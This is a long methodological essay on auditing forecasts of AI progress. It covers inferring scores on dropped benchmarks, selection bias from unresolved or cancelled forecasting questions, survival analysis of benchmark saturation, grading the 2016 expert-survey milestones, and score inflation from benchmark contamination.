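The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability, is steeper for a test whose questions are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard questions.

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They found the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would not change the predictions, so they set the scale by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 has 1.97, and GPT-5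 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

Suppose a benchmark fell out of use after GPT-4 scored 25% on it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45%. Inverting the curve turns a score *s* into ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is −1.10 for GPT-4 and −0.20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The slope is the difference between these values divided by the difference in the two models' capability, 0.90 / 0.37 = 2.43. The benchmark's difficulty is then 2.05. GPT-5's capability is 0.60 above that, so it should score σ(2.43 × 0.60), or about 81%.

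With so few results, small changes in one score greatly affect the estimate. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 40% instead of 45%, the inferred score for GPT-5 would be 70%. The method requires models with scores on both the dropped benchmark and several others, and Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on more than three benchmarks.

Across the whole dataset, the mean squared error is 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 points. Scores inferred with that accuracy would have been enough to show that the 2022 forecast for MATH was far too low. They would have been no use for the contest's other two tests, where the forecasts missed by −3.8 and +2.3 points, because an inferred score could easily have made a forecast that was too low look too high, or the reverse.

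The method also works less well for benchmarks that people dropped early. If every model scored close to zero, the results all lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about how difficult the test is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Overestimating difficulty makes the inferred scores too low, which makes forecasters look too optimistic.

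The most important assumption is that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but adopt it for simplicity. It works fairly well because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but there are exceptions. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests multimodal abilities, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. *C* captures what the benchmarks have in common, so it is little help in estimating scores on a dropped test that depends mostly on something else.

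Robust CIFAR-10 is an extreme case because its record holders, image classifiers trained to resist attacks, have no scores on MMLU or SWE-bench. Ho and colleagues also tried to leave out models heavily optimised for one benchmark. So there is no sound way to place this test on the scale. An auditor who did so anyway, assuming a slope of 1 and growth of 0.42 units a year, would estimate that accuracy rose from 66.6% in June 2022 to 82% by June 2024. That growth rate is the one Ho and colleagues find when they include data from before 2023. Accuracy actually reached 73.7%, so the estimate would hide much of the evidence that robustness progressed slowly.

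The choice of benchmarks behind the scale makes this worse, because they come from a collection that favours tests that are widely used, economically relevant and not yet saturated. The scale includes neither Something Something v2 nor robust CIFAR-10. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly removed benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year. This suggests that accidental gaps have little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't show what the estimate would be if the collection included tests that people abandoned because models were making no progress on them.

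To check for selective reporting, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with recent ones on which none had. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group. This difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress and could be due to chance. *C* may therefore carry over reasonably well between reported and unreported tests of similar abilities. This is compatible with *AI in 2025*, a sceptical review of that year's progress, which considers most benchmarks weak guides even to how models rank but rates the index that Epoch AI builds with this method among the least untrustworthy measures.

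An auditor can test a method for inferring a dropped benchmark's missing scores by hiding its last few known scores and inferring them from the rest. If the inferred scores are off by 15 points, the auditor should record the missing outcome as a range of at least 15 points on either side of the estimate and label it as inferred.

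## Counting forecasts that have not resolved

A question about when an event will happen has no outcome until the event happens, even if everyone is still following the subject. Leaving open questions out of the record makes forecasters' predicted dates look too late, even if their forecasts were perfect.

Suppose a forecaster is asked when each of 100 events will happen, and each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. The forecaster knows this and gives a median of five years for each. After two years, about twenty of the events have happened. Someone who checked only those twenty would find that every event came at least three years before its median, and would conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated progress. The other eighty questions would correct this impression, but they have not resolved yet.

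Epidemiologists have the same problem early in an outbreak, when they can measure only the delays that have already ended. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 31 March could be in that sample only if they died within about five days, so the sample makes the time from illness to death look shorter than it was. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* describes the same problem for the time from infection to first symptoms. The effect is strongest among the newest cases for date questions too, since a question that opened last month can have an outcome only if its event happened within weeks.

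Yes/no questions with deadlines have a milder form of the problem. "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve Yes in 2026, but usually can't resolve No until 2030. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 such questions and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of every event. While some deadlines were still in the future, events in the resolved questions had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The gap closed once every deadline had passed.

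Lehmann also examined 2,018 yes/no questions on Metaculus that had resolved as of August 2024. Only 35 (1.7%) had resolved early and still had deadlines in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record, but anyone who analyses the raw data has to make the correction themselves.

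Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. A record made up of resolved date questions would give that impression whether or not it was true.

Such a record can also omit a forecast that gave too early a date. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus community's median date in 2023 for the first "weakly general" AI was January 2026, compared with October 2042 a year earlier. To qualify, a single system must do several things, including solving the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Later in 2026, the question was still open on Metaculus, with a median of 3 September 2027.

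If the event comes in September 2027, the 2022 forecast will have been fifteen years too late and the 2023 forecast twenty months too early. Until then, a record of resolved questions will include neither forecast. One late event would be weak evidence against the 2023 forecasters, since half of all events should come after a well-calibrated median.

### Forty-one date questions

In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, went through all 259 AI questions on Metaculus. For each, Dillon took the community's forecast a quarter of the way between the opening and closing dates. This counted every question once and avoided forecasts from the final days, when the answer is often obvious.

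Of the 41 date questions, seven had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the community's median date, and five came before the 25th percentile, the date by which the community gave the event a one-in-four chance of happening. Judging by these seven questions, forecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

Dillon suspected a selection effect and therefore checked how likely the community had thought each of the 41 events was to happen by the time of the study. The data gave only the quartiles of each forecast, so Dillon could estimate only a range for the number of events the community had expected.

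| Community's chance that the event would have happened | Questions | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |

The community gave each of eleven events at least a 25% chance, and the forecasts implied that between 5.75 and 8.5 of them would happen. Only four did. This reverses the apparent lesson, as forecasters now seem to have expected slightly too much. Grouping these eleven questions is fair because they were selected by their forecasts, not their outcomes.

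The evidence for this new conclusion is thin. If the outcomes were independent and every probability was at the bottom of its range, four or fewer of the eleven events would happen about 20% of the time. With probabilities in the middle of each range, that falls to 3%. One resolution is also doubtful, because commenters on Metaculus thought that one of the five most likely events had happened. Counting it would bring the total to five, and five or fewer would happen 43% of the time with probabilities at the bottom of each range.

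Three of the thirty unlikely events happened, which is more than expected if the community gave each a 1% chance and fewer than expected if it gave each 20%. Across all 41 questions, the community expected between 5.75 and 16 events, and seven happened. Dillon's data therefore no longer support the claim that forecasters were too slow, but they don't establish that forecasters were too fast.

The outcomes are also not independent, since a single advance in AI can bring about several events at once. If ten events each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is about one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in two if a single breakthrough would decide all ten. Real AI questions lie between these extremes, so assuming independence makes a shortfall look more surprising than it is.

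### Yes/no questions and overdue ones

Dillon also studied 41 resolved yes/no questions about whether some development would occur by a deadline. The community's median probabilities added up to about 17.5 events, and 11 occurred. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events. Dillon repeated the calculation for a more cautious forecaster, at the 25th percentile of the community, who expected 13.65 events, and the chance rose to 25%.

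Early resolution cannot explain this shortfall, because it biases the sample toward events that happened. Correcting for it would, if anything, make the shortfall bigger, though probably not by much, because all the questions had horizons of less than a year. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports a similar tendency to overestimate the chance of a Yes on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook.

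The problem did not show up in the Brier score. The community scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if its forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. Squaring the errors removes their direction, and a group that expects too many events can still score well by being right about the unlikely ones. In 2023 Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved AI questions. That is reasonable evidence that the community does better than answering 50% every time, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts lean towards fast or slow progress.

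Many other questions in Dillon's data were past their resolution dates but still unresolved. The person who had written many of them told Dillon that up to 40 would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened. Dillon's conclusions rested on 64 resolved questions, so 40 more would have made up 38% of the enlarged record and could have moved the result in either direction.

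An auditor should check whether each event happened, not just whether the platform has resolved the question. Otherwise an event that nobody recorded will count as one that never happened, and the forecasters will look too optimistic.

### Adding up the probabilities

Dillon's approach works for any set of forecasts about whether or when something will happen. The auditor fixes an audit date and lists every forecast in the cohort, resolved or not. For each one, let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by the audit date. The expected number of events is the sum

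*E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The auditor then counts the events that happened, *O*, and compares *O* with *E*. If *O* is larger than *E*, events came faster than forecast. In the invented record of 100 date questions, each event had a 20% chance of happening within two years, so *E* is 20. About 20 happened, so the auditor correctly finds nothing wrong with the forecaster.

If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the count is

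√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ) )

For the invented record, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so a count from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. Correlated outcomes widen the range.

Medical researchers use the same comparison to test models that predict illness. They usually report the ratio *O*/*E* and call the comparison "calibration-in-the-large", as *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* explains. The ratio for Dillon's yes/no questions is 11/17.5, or 0.63. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* also recommends following the two counts through time, because the totals can match even when a model predicts too few early cases and too many late ones. Forecasts of AI milestones could have the same problem, predicting progress that is too slow for the next year and too fast for the next ten.

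The check requires a probability for the audit date, but many forecasters give one only for a later deadline. Lehmann suggests estimating the missing probability using an assumption, such as a constant risk over time, though it would be better to collect each forecast as a full distribution over dates.

The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts about the end of 2026 as they stood on 13 August. The forecasts, made in January, gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by 31 December and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so the expected number of successes by the deadline was five. The August review came about 60% of the way through the period. Assuming a constant risk, an 80% chance by the deadline is a 62% chance by the review date, and a 20% chance is 12.5%, so the expected count at the review was 3.7.

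By August AI had clearly done two of the tasks. It had played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three tasks were unclear. AI could probably create a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, and might have been able to organise a child's birthday party. It had found proofs good enough for a top mathematics journal, but perhaps could not write the paper by itself. It had not yet done the other five, which included planning a wedding, so the count is between two and five. That range is compatible with Planned Obsolescence's judgement that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but also with progress at the predicted speed.

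The timing of the review was not neutral either, because news of AI proving theorems prompted it. If people tend to audit forecasts just after a surprising success, they will find more early successes than they would on a date chosen in advance. The review did cover all ten forecasts. A list of only the completed tasks would have shown every one finished months before its deadline.

Instead of adding up probabilities, one can drop every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already resolved. Lehmann recommends this for data on yes/no questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) propose a similar rule for testing AI systems as forecasters, using a question only if every possible answer could be checked by now. Their example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who sees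 it in a test graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

Dropping questions is simple and needs no assumption about how risk is spread over time. However, it would remove most questions that ask when something will happen, because they often have no deadline. The auditor needs the expected count for those.

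### Why fixed-date questions suffer less

A fixed-date question comes due on the same day whether progress was fast or slow, so early events are not overrepresented among resolved questions. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to over six years. The questions covered quantities such as the top score on a benchmark or the number of papers in a research field by a certain date. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously.

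*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the percentile at which each outcome fell in Metaculus's forecast. If an outcome is at the 90th percentile, the forecast gave only a 10% chance to anything higher. For a well-calibrated forecaster, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread, and so no evidence of bias.

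Prieto then separated the questions by subject and found that forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of publications. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. These errors had cancelled out in the total. The same forecasters would have appeared to underestimate progress overall if the tournament had included more benchmark questions, and to overestimate it if there had been more questions about publications.

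The benchmark result is the relevant one for an audit of capability forecasts. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures reflect AI progress at all. One was based on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and another, the number of new papers over six months, may depend largely on conference deadlines. Temporary jumps in the price of graphics chips probably caused the biggest misses on computing power.

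Fixed dates also make it easier to spot overconfidence. Dillon's data included 16 resolved numeric questions, of which half turned out faster or less safe than the community had predicted and half slower or safer, showing no lean in either direction. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell inside the community's central 50% interval, when about eight should have. Similarly, Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

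Some selection remains because the tournament's record is missing 42 questions. Some of these had dates after June 2023, and others may have lacked a clear answer, which is also a problem with cancelled questions. A question whose date had not arrived was not excluded because of its outcome, but leaving out all the later dates limits the record to one period. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were brand new or still unreleased when most of the 69 questions reached their dates. If benchmark progress sped up after that, forecasts would have underestimated it more on the later questions than on the ones Prieto could score. Prieto found no strong evidence that longer horizons made forecasts less accurate, but compared only horizons of under one year with horizons of about two years.

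### How long benchmarks last

Sometimes the auditor needs to know how long a type of event usually takes, for example to judge a forecast that models will saturate half of all new benchmarks within three years. Averaging the saturation times of only the benchmarks that have already saturated would repeat the mistake of scoring only resolved date questions. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, also includes cases where the event has not happened. These cases are called "censored", meaning we know only that the event had not happened when observation stopped.

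This invented example covers ten benchmarks, each for the 36 months after its release. Four saturate, at months 12, 18, 24 and 30. Researchers abandon two others, at months 15 and 20, before they saturate. The last four are still in use and unsaturated at month 36. The four that saturated took 21 months on average, although most of the ten were not observed to saturate within 36 months.

The standard method for censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Each time a benchmark saturates, the auditor counts how many benchmarks people were still following just before and works out what fraction of those stayed unsaturated. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share that lasts:

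9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.525

The estimated share that has saturated by month 36 is therefore 47.5%. The denominators fall from 10 to 8 and from 8 to 6 because each time one benchmark saturated and another was abandoned, and both leave the count. The four benchmarks still open at month 36 have no saturation date, but they lower the estimate because every denominator includes them.

A different method treats abandonment as a competing outcome, which ends a benchmark's history just as saturation does. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) sets out the calculation. The auditor finds the share of all benchmarks that have neither saturated nor been dropped just before each saturation, multiplies it by the fraction of the remaining benchmarks that then saturate, and adds up the results. For example, just before month 18, 80% of the benchmarks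 remain, eight in all, and one of them saturates, which adds 0.8 × 1/8 = 10%.

| Month | Event | Still followed just before | Saturated so far, Kaplan-Meier | Saturated so far, competing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | saturation | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 15 | abandonment | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 18 | saturation | 8 | 21.3% | 20% |
| 20 | abandonment | 7 | 21.3% | 20% |
| 24 | saturation | 6 | 34.4% | 30% |
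| 30 | saturation | 5 | 47.5% | 40% |

The second method gives 40%, or four benchmarks out of ten. The answer is rarely this easy to see in real data, because some benchmarks will have come out only a year before the audit. Those are censored for a harmless reason, and both methods can handle them.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 47.5% rather than 40% because it assumes that the two abandoned benchmarks would have saturated at the same rate as the benchmarks people kept following. In effect, it gives the one abandoned at month 15 a 42% chance of saturating by month 36, and the one abandoned at month 20 a 33% chance. Together they add 0.75 of a benchmark to the four that did saturate, which makes 4.75 out of ten, or 47.5%.

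It is reasonable to assume that lost cases face the same risk as the others if the reason for losing them has nothing to do with the event. Satagopan and colleagues call this noninformative censoring and give the example of a patient who is still alive when a study closes. Censoring is informative if the reason for it alters the chance of the event. A breast cancer patient who has her ovaries removed as a precaution is much less likely to develop ovarian cancer, so it would be wrong to assume she faces the same risk as the other patients.

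Abandoned benchmarks are probably more like the second patient. If researchers gave up on a test because models were making no progress, it would have saturated later than the others or not at all, and Kaplan-Meier overstates how quickly models master new tests. If they lost interest because scores were already close to the ceiling, Kaplan-Meier understates that speed. If both abandoned benchmarks had been about to saturate, the figure would be 60%.

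We cannot tell from the data which is true, because nobody observes what would have happened to an abandoned benchmark. Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, calls the independence assumption untestable and shows how badly it can fail. For 81 transplant patients, the Kaplan-Meier estimates were 58% for death from the treatment within three years and 50% for relapse. The study counted only whichever came first for each patient, so the two estimates should total no more than 100%, but they add up to 108%. Treating the two as competing outcomes gave 50% and 30%, leaving 20% of the patients alive and free of disease.

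The ten benchmarks show the same fault on a smaller scale. Treating saturated benchmarks as censored gives a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 23.8% abandoned by month 36. Adding this to the 47.5% estimate for saturation gives 71%, although only six of the ten benchmarks had saturated or been abandoned.

A forecast that 45% of the benchmarks would saturate within 36 months was slightly too slow by the Kaplan-Meier figure of 47.5%, but slightly too fast by the other figure, 40%. Which figure to use should depend on the forecast's wording. If the forecast was about published scores, an abandoned benchmark did not saturate, and 40% is the right comparison. If it was about what models would have achieved had everyone kept testing, 40% is the wrong comparison, and 47.5% is right only if the two abandoned benchmarks were typical.

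Both methods also need cases similar enough to share a rate. Ten language benchmarks from the same year might qualify, but a set of date questions covering video games, robots and general AI would not. Lehmann notes that forecasting data in general often concern unrelated events rather than a single population. The expected count still works for such a mixture because each forecast has its own probability.

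## Handling milestones nobody tested and questions that were cancelled

To compare expected events with actual ones, an auditor has to know which events happened. Sometimes this is unknown because nobody has tried the task, or because the organisation that was supposed to publish the answer has stopped publishing it.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best players of the video game StarCraft 2. The list is a good cohort because the organisers fixed it before anyone knew the outcomes. Each respondent saw only four tasks, chosen at random.

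AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The organisers told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to do it. Respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

Nobody can observe feasibility directly, so Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition of feasibility gives a lab up to a year to do the work, Levermore used the forecasts for five and a half years out. The experts had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then. Levermore judged that ten had happened, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

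The first version of this analysis gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later, Levermore changed two judgments, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in a game. The number of tasks counted as achieved stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21. Levermore had rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. The StarCraft forecast was rounded to 50%, so its squared error was 0.25 under either judgment. The forecast for explaining moves was rounded to 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks and accounted for the whole increase.

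Levermore also calculated how the experts would have scored if they had expected every milestone later or sooner than they did:

| Expected waiting time | Brier score, first version | Brier score, revised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As forecast | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Shifting the forecasts in either direction makes them less accurate, so on these judgements the experts were not biased either way. Their score is not impressive. Someone who expected nine milestones but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore points out that the rounding probably makes the experts look somewhat worse than they were.

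### Impossible or just untried

Levermore marked 22 milestones as not met, including tasks that AI could not do and tasks that nobody had seriously attempted. Only the tasks that AI could not do count as misses for a forecast about feasibility.

One milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard benchmark. There are hundreds of Atari games, and Levermore counted the milestone as not met. But researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from the games that met a few practical conditions, so there is little reason to think the rest are much harder. The task was more likely than not feasible by 2023, even though nobody had tested every game. Counting the milestone as met would raise the total to eleven. It would also raise the Brier score to 0.24, because the experts had given the milestone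 only a 10% chance.

The experts gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, within four years and a 90% chance within six. It had not happened by 2023. The writer Scott Alexander graded the 32 milestones that year in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that Angry Birds was the only one to fall outside the experts' 90% range. The game has its own AI contest, but no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt. The contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, so the forecast may have changed how hard people tried. The worst miss in the record may therefore be due more to labs' lack of interest than to the limits of AI.

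Both graders were more generous about poker. The milestone was to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals, including a former World Series champion, at six-player Texas hold'em. It never entered the World Series, where the tables are bigger and the players sit face to face. Levermore and all three judges Alexander mentions counted the milestone as met. This is a reasonable verdict on feasibility, but by the same standard the Atari milestone would probably have counted as met too. A strict grader who rejected both would count nine milestones instead of ten.

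When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the median respondent expected the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Alexander concludes that the experts had failed to notice what AI could already do, but they may also have read the milestone more strictly, with a harder task in mind.

Even one careful grader can be inconsistent. Alexander's first table lists eleven milestones as met: Levermore's ten plus the history essay. A later table in the same article lists only nine, leaving out transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video.

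An auditor can reduce the problem by marking a milestone "not met" only if a well-resourced team tried and fell short. If no serious attempt is on record, the outcome is unknown, and the auditor should count it first as a failure and then as a success to see how much the track record changes. Counting every untried task as a failure would make the forecasters look too optimistic, just as unrecorded events do.

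Levermore's interval shows how far the result can move:

| Milestones counted as met | Share of the 32 | Ratio to the 9 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.11 |
| 15 | 47% | 1.67 |

The experts expected about nine milestones to be met, which is slightly too many if the count is seven and far too few if it is fifteen. If the outcomes were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be about 2.2, so seven or ten would be unremarkable but fifteen would be surprising. The 2023 grading is therefore compatible with forecasts that were accurate or that clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but it gives very little support to the view that they overestimated it. The figure of nine is also rough, since Levermore estimated it by eye from forecasts that allow anything from 6 to 17.

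### The milestones since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a full rescoring since 2023, although at least two more milestones have plainly fallen.

ChatGPT was already close to meeting the history essay milestone. Levermore had a history teacher mark its essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, and the teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. Levermore later wrote that GPT-4 probably met the standard, and that OpenAI seemed to have finished building it by February 2023. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March, so the milestone still counted as unmet in the scoring, even though it was feasible by the survey's own definition.

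The other is to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. The experts gave this a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2051. In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a lab with such a system could surely match the best Putnam entrants. A related milestone, proving theorems worthy of top journals, had a median date of 2066. AI has now found such proofs, but the milestone also requires the system to find them routinely and to come up with the theorems itself.

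That makes at least twelve, if Levermore's ten are correct. Translation, reading aloud and telephone banking are good candidates too, but someone would have to check each against its wording.

Anyone who rescores the list now will also find that the forecasts differ depending on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents for years and others for the probability that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median ten-year probabilities, which fell due in 2026, add up to 12.9 milestones, while the answers given in years imply at least 18 by the same date. If the true count is 15, the experts underestimated progress when asked for probabilities and overestimated it when asked for years. The auditor should choose one version, or commit to reporting both, before grading anything.

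### A question that lost its subject

An untried task can still be tried later. A cancelled question may never get an answer.

Forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey gave a median 40% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" risk rating for persuasion by the end of the year, but OpenAI dropped the category in April. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to other OpenAI policies, such as limits on the use of its products for political campaigning. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

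Whether this biases the record depends on why OpenAI removed the category. If the company expected a High rating soon, the record lost an event that forecasters had thought less likely than not. If persuasion didn't fit the criteria, we can't infer anything about the outcome from its removal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger TheZvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that many persuasion risks need societal solutions. In Fortune (2025), a policy researcher at RAND Europe read the change in much the same way, while another critic accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but in any case OpenAI was able to end a question about itself.

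The timing of a cancellation also matters. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy had already risen before April, so the survey's questions about them resolved Yes. OpenAI broke up the autonomy category in the same revision. If the autonomy rating had not risen by then, that question could have been cancelled too. A mid-year cancellation therefore biases the record in the same direction as counting only resolved date questions.

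Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been cancelled. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their AI system, mostly about politics and economics. The expert found that three should be void because the data source was unavailable, in one case because of a US government shutdown.

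### What to do with a cancelled question

**Voiding** the question is the usual choice, and AI Digest did this for the persuasion question. Nobody has to invent an outcome, and forecasters can know the rule in advance. But whoever keeps the record could void the questions that are going badly, so voided questions, like other removed entries, should stay visible with their last forecasts. Leaving a question open is worse. In July 2026, Metaculus still showed its copy of the persuasion question as unresolved, with a 15% chance of an event whose deadline had passed seven months earlier.

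A resolver who read the question literally could have answered No, because it asked whether OpenAI would report a High rating and OpenAI reported none. But that would reward forecasters who doubted AI's persuasive ability just because OpenAI changed its reporting.

A **substitute measure** keeps more of the evidence. The survey's question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is an example. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would not be able to resolve it, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI still lists it as a Yes in the final results. The old and new standards for a High rating are similar, since both concern meaningful help for people with only basic training, but the new category covers only biological and chemical threats.

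Resolving this one question as Yes raised the mean Brier score on the resolved risk questions from 0.14 to 0.26. The substitution looks fair, and it made the forecasters look worse. But someone who chooses a substitute after the results are known can usually find one that gives the answer they prefer, so the safest substitute is one that the question's author named at the start.

The auditor can **ask a panel** to judge an event that left plenty of evidence but no official verdict. Several informed people are less likely than one to make an eccentric judgement, but whoever chooses them can favour people likely to reach a particular verdict. It helps to choose the panel before the evidence is in, hide the forecasts from its members and publish their individual votes.

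Panels can also answer questions that they should annul. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to resolve 1,499 questions, with a different model to settle disagreements. That model annulled only five questions, and the main agents annulled none. In the sample of 100 that the expert checked, three questions should have been void, but two of them had been resolved Yes or No. At a rate of two per 100, about thirty of the 1,499 questions have an outcome that the evidence cannot support.

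The remaining choice is to score the question once as a Yes and once as a No, and **report the range**. For persuasion, this gives a mean score of 0.23 to 0.28 on the four risk questions. This method assumes nothing about the missing outcome, but the range widens with every cancelled question. If 8% of questions are cancelled, as on Metaculus, the share of events that happened is uncertain by eight percentage points. A forecaster with a poor record could exploit this by disputing resolutions until the range is too wide to be informative.

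The auditor can sometimes narrow the range by using the part of the year before the cancellation. OpenAI dropped the category on 15 April 2025, and the rating had not risen by then. Assuming a constant risk, a 40% chance for all of 2025 is about a 14% chance by that date. In a count of expected events, the question can therefore add 0.14 to the expected total and nothing to the actual total, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what would have happened in the rest of the year.

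## Checking whether a high score reflects real capability

Even when a question resolves correctly, a forecast may be right about a benchmark score but wrong about the ability it is meant to measure. The main cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination raises scores, which makes progress look faster than it was and forecasts look too conservative. Errors in the test usually have the opposite effect.

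### How scores rise without the ability

The crudest form is verbatim leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and copied a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

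The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost 1.3, 1.5 and 5.0 points.

Marking every memorised question wrong is too harsh, because a model may also be able to solve some of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ERNIE scored 91.2% and reproduced 80.1% of the questions. Marking those wrong lowers its score to 17.2%. Those correct answers all come from the 19.9% of questions it did not reproduce, so ERNIE got about 86% of that group right. That is probably much closer to its real ability than 17%, though it may still be too high, since ERNIE could have seen those questions too.

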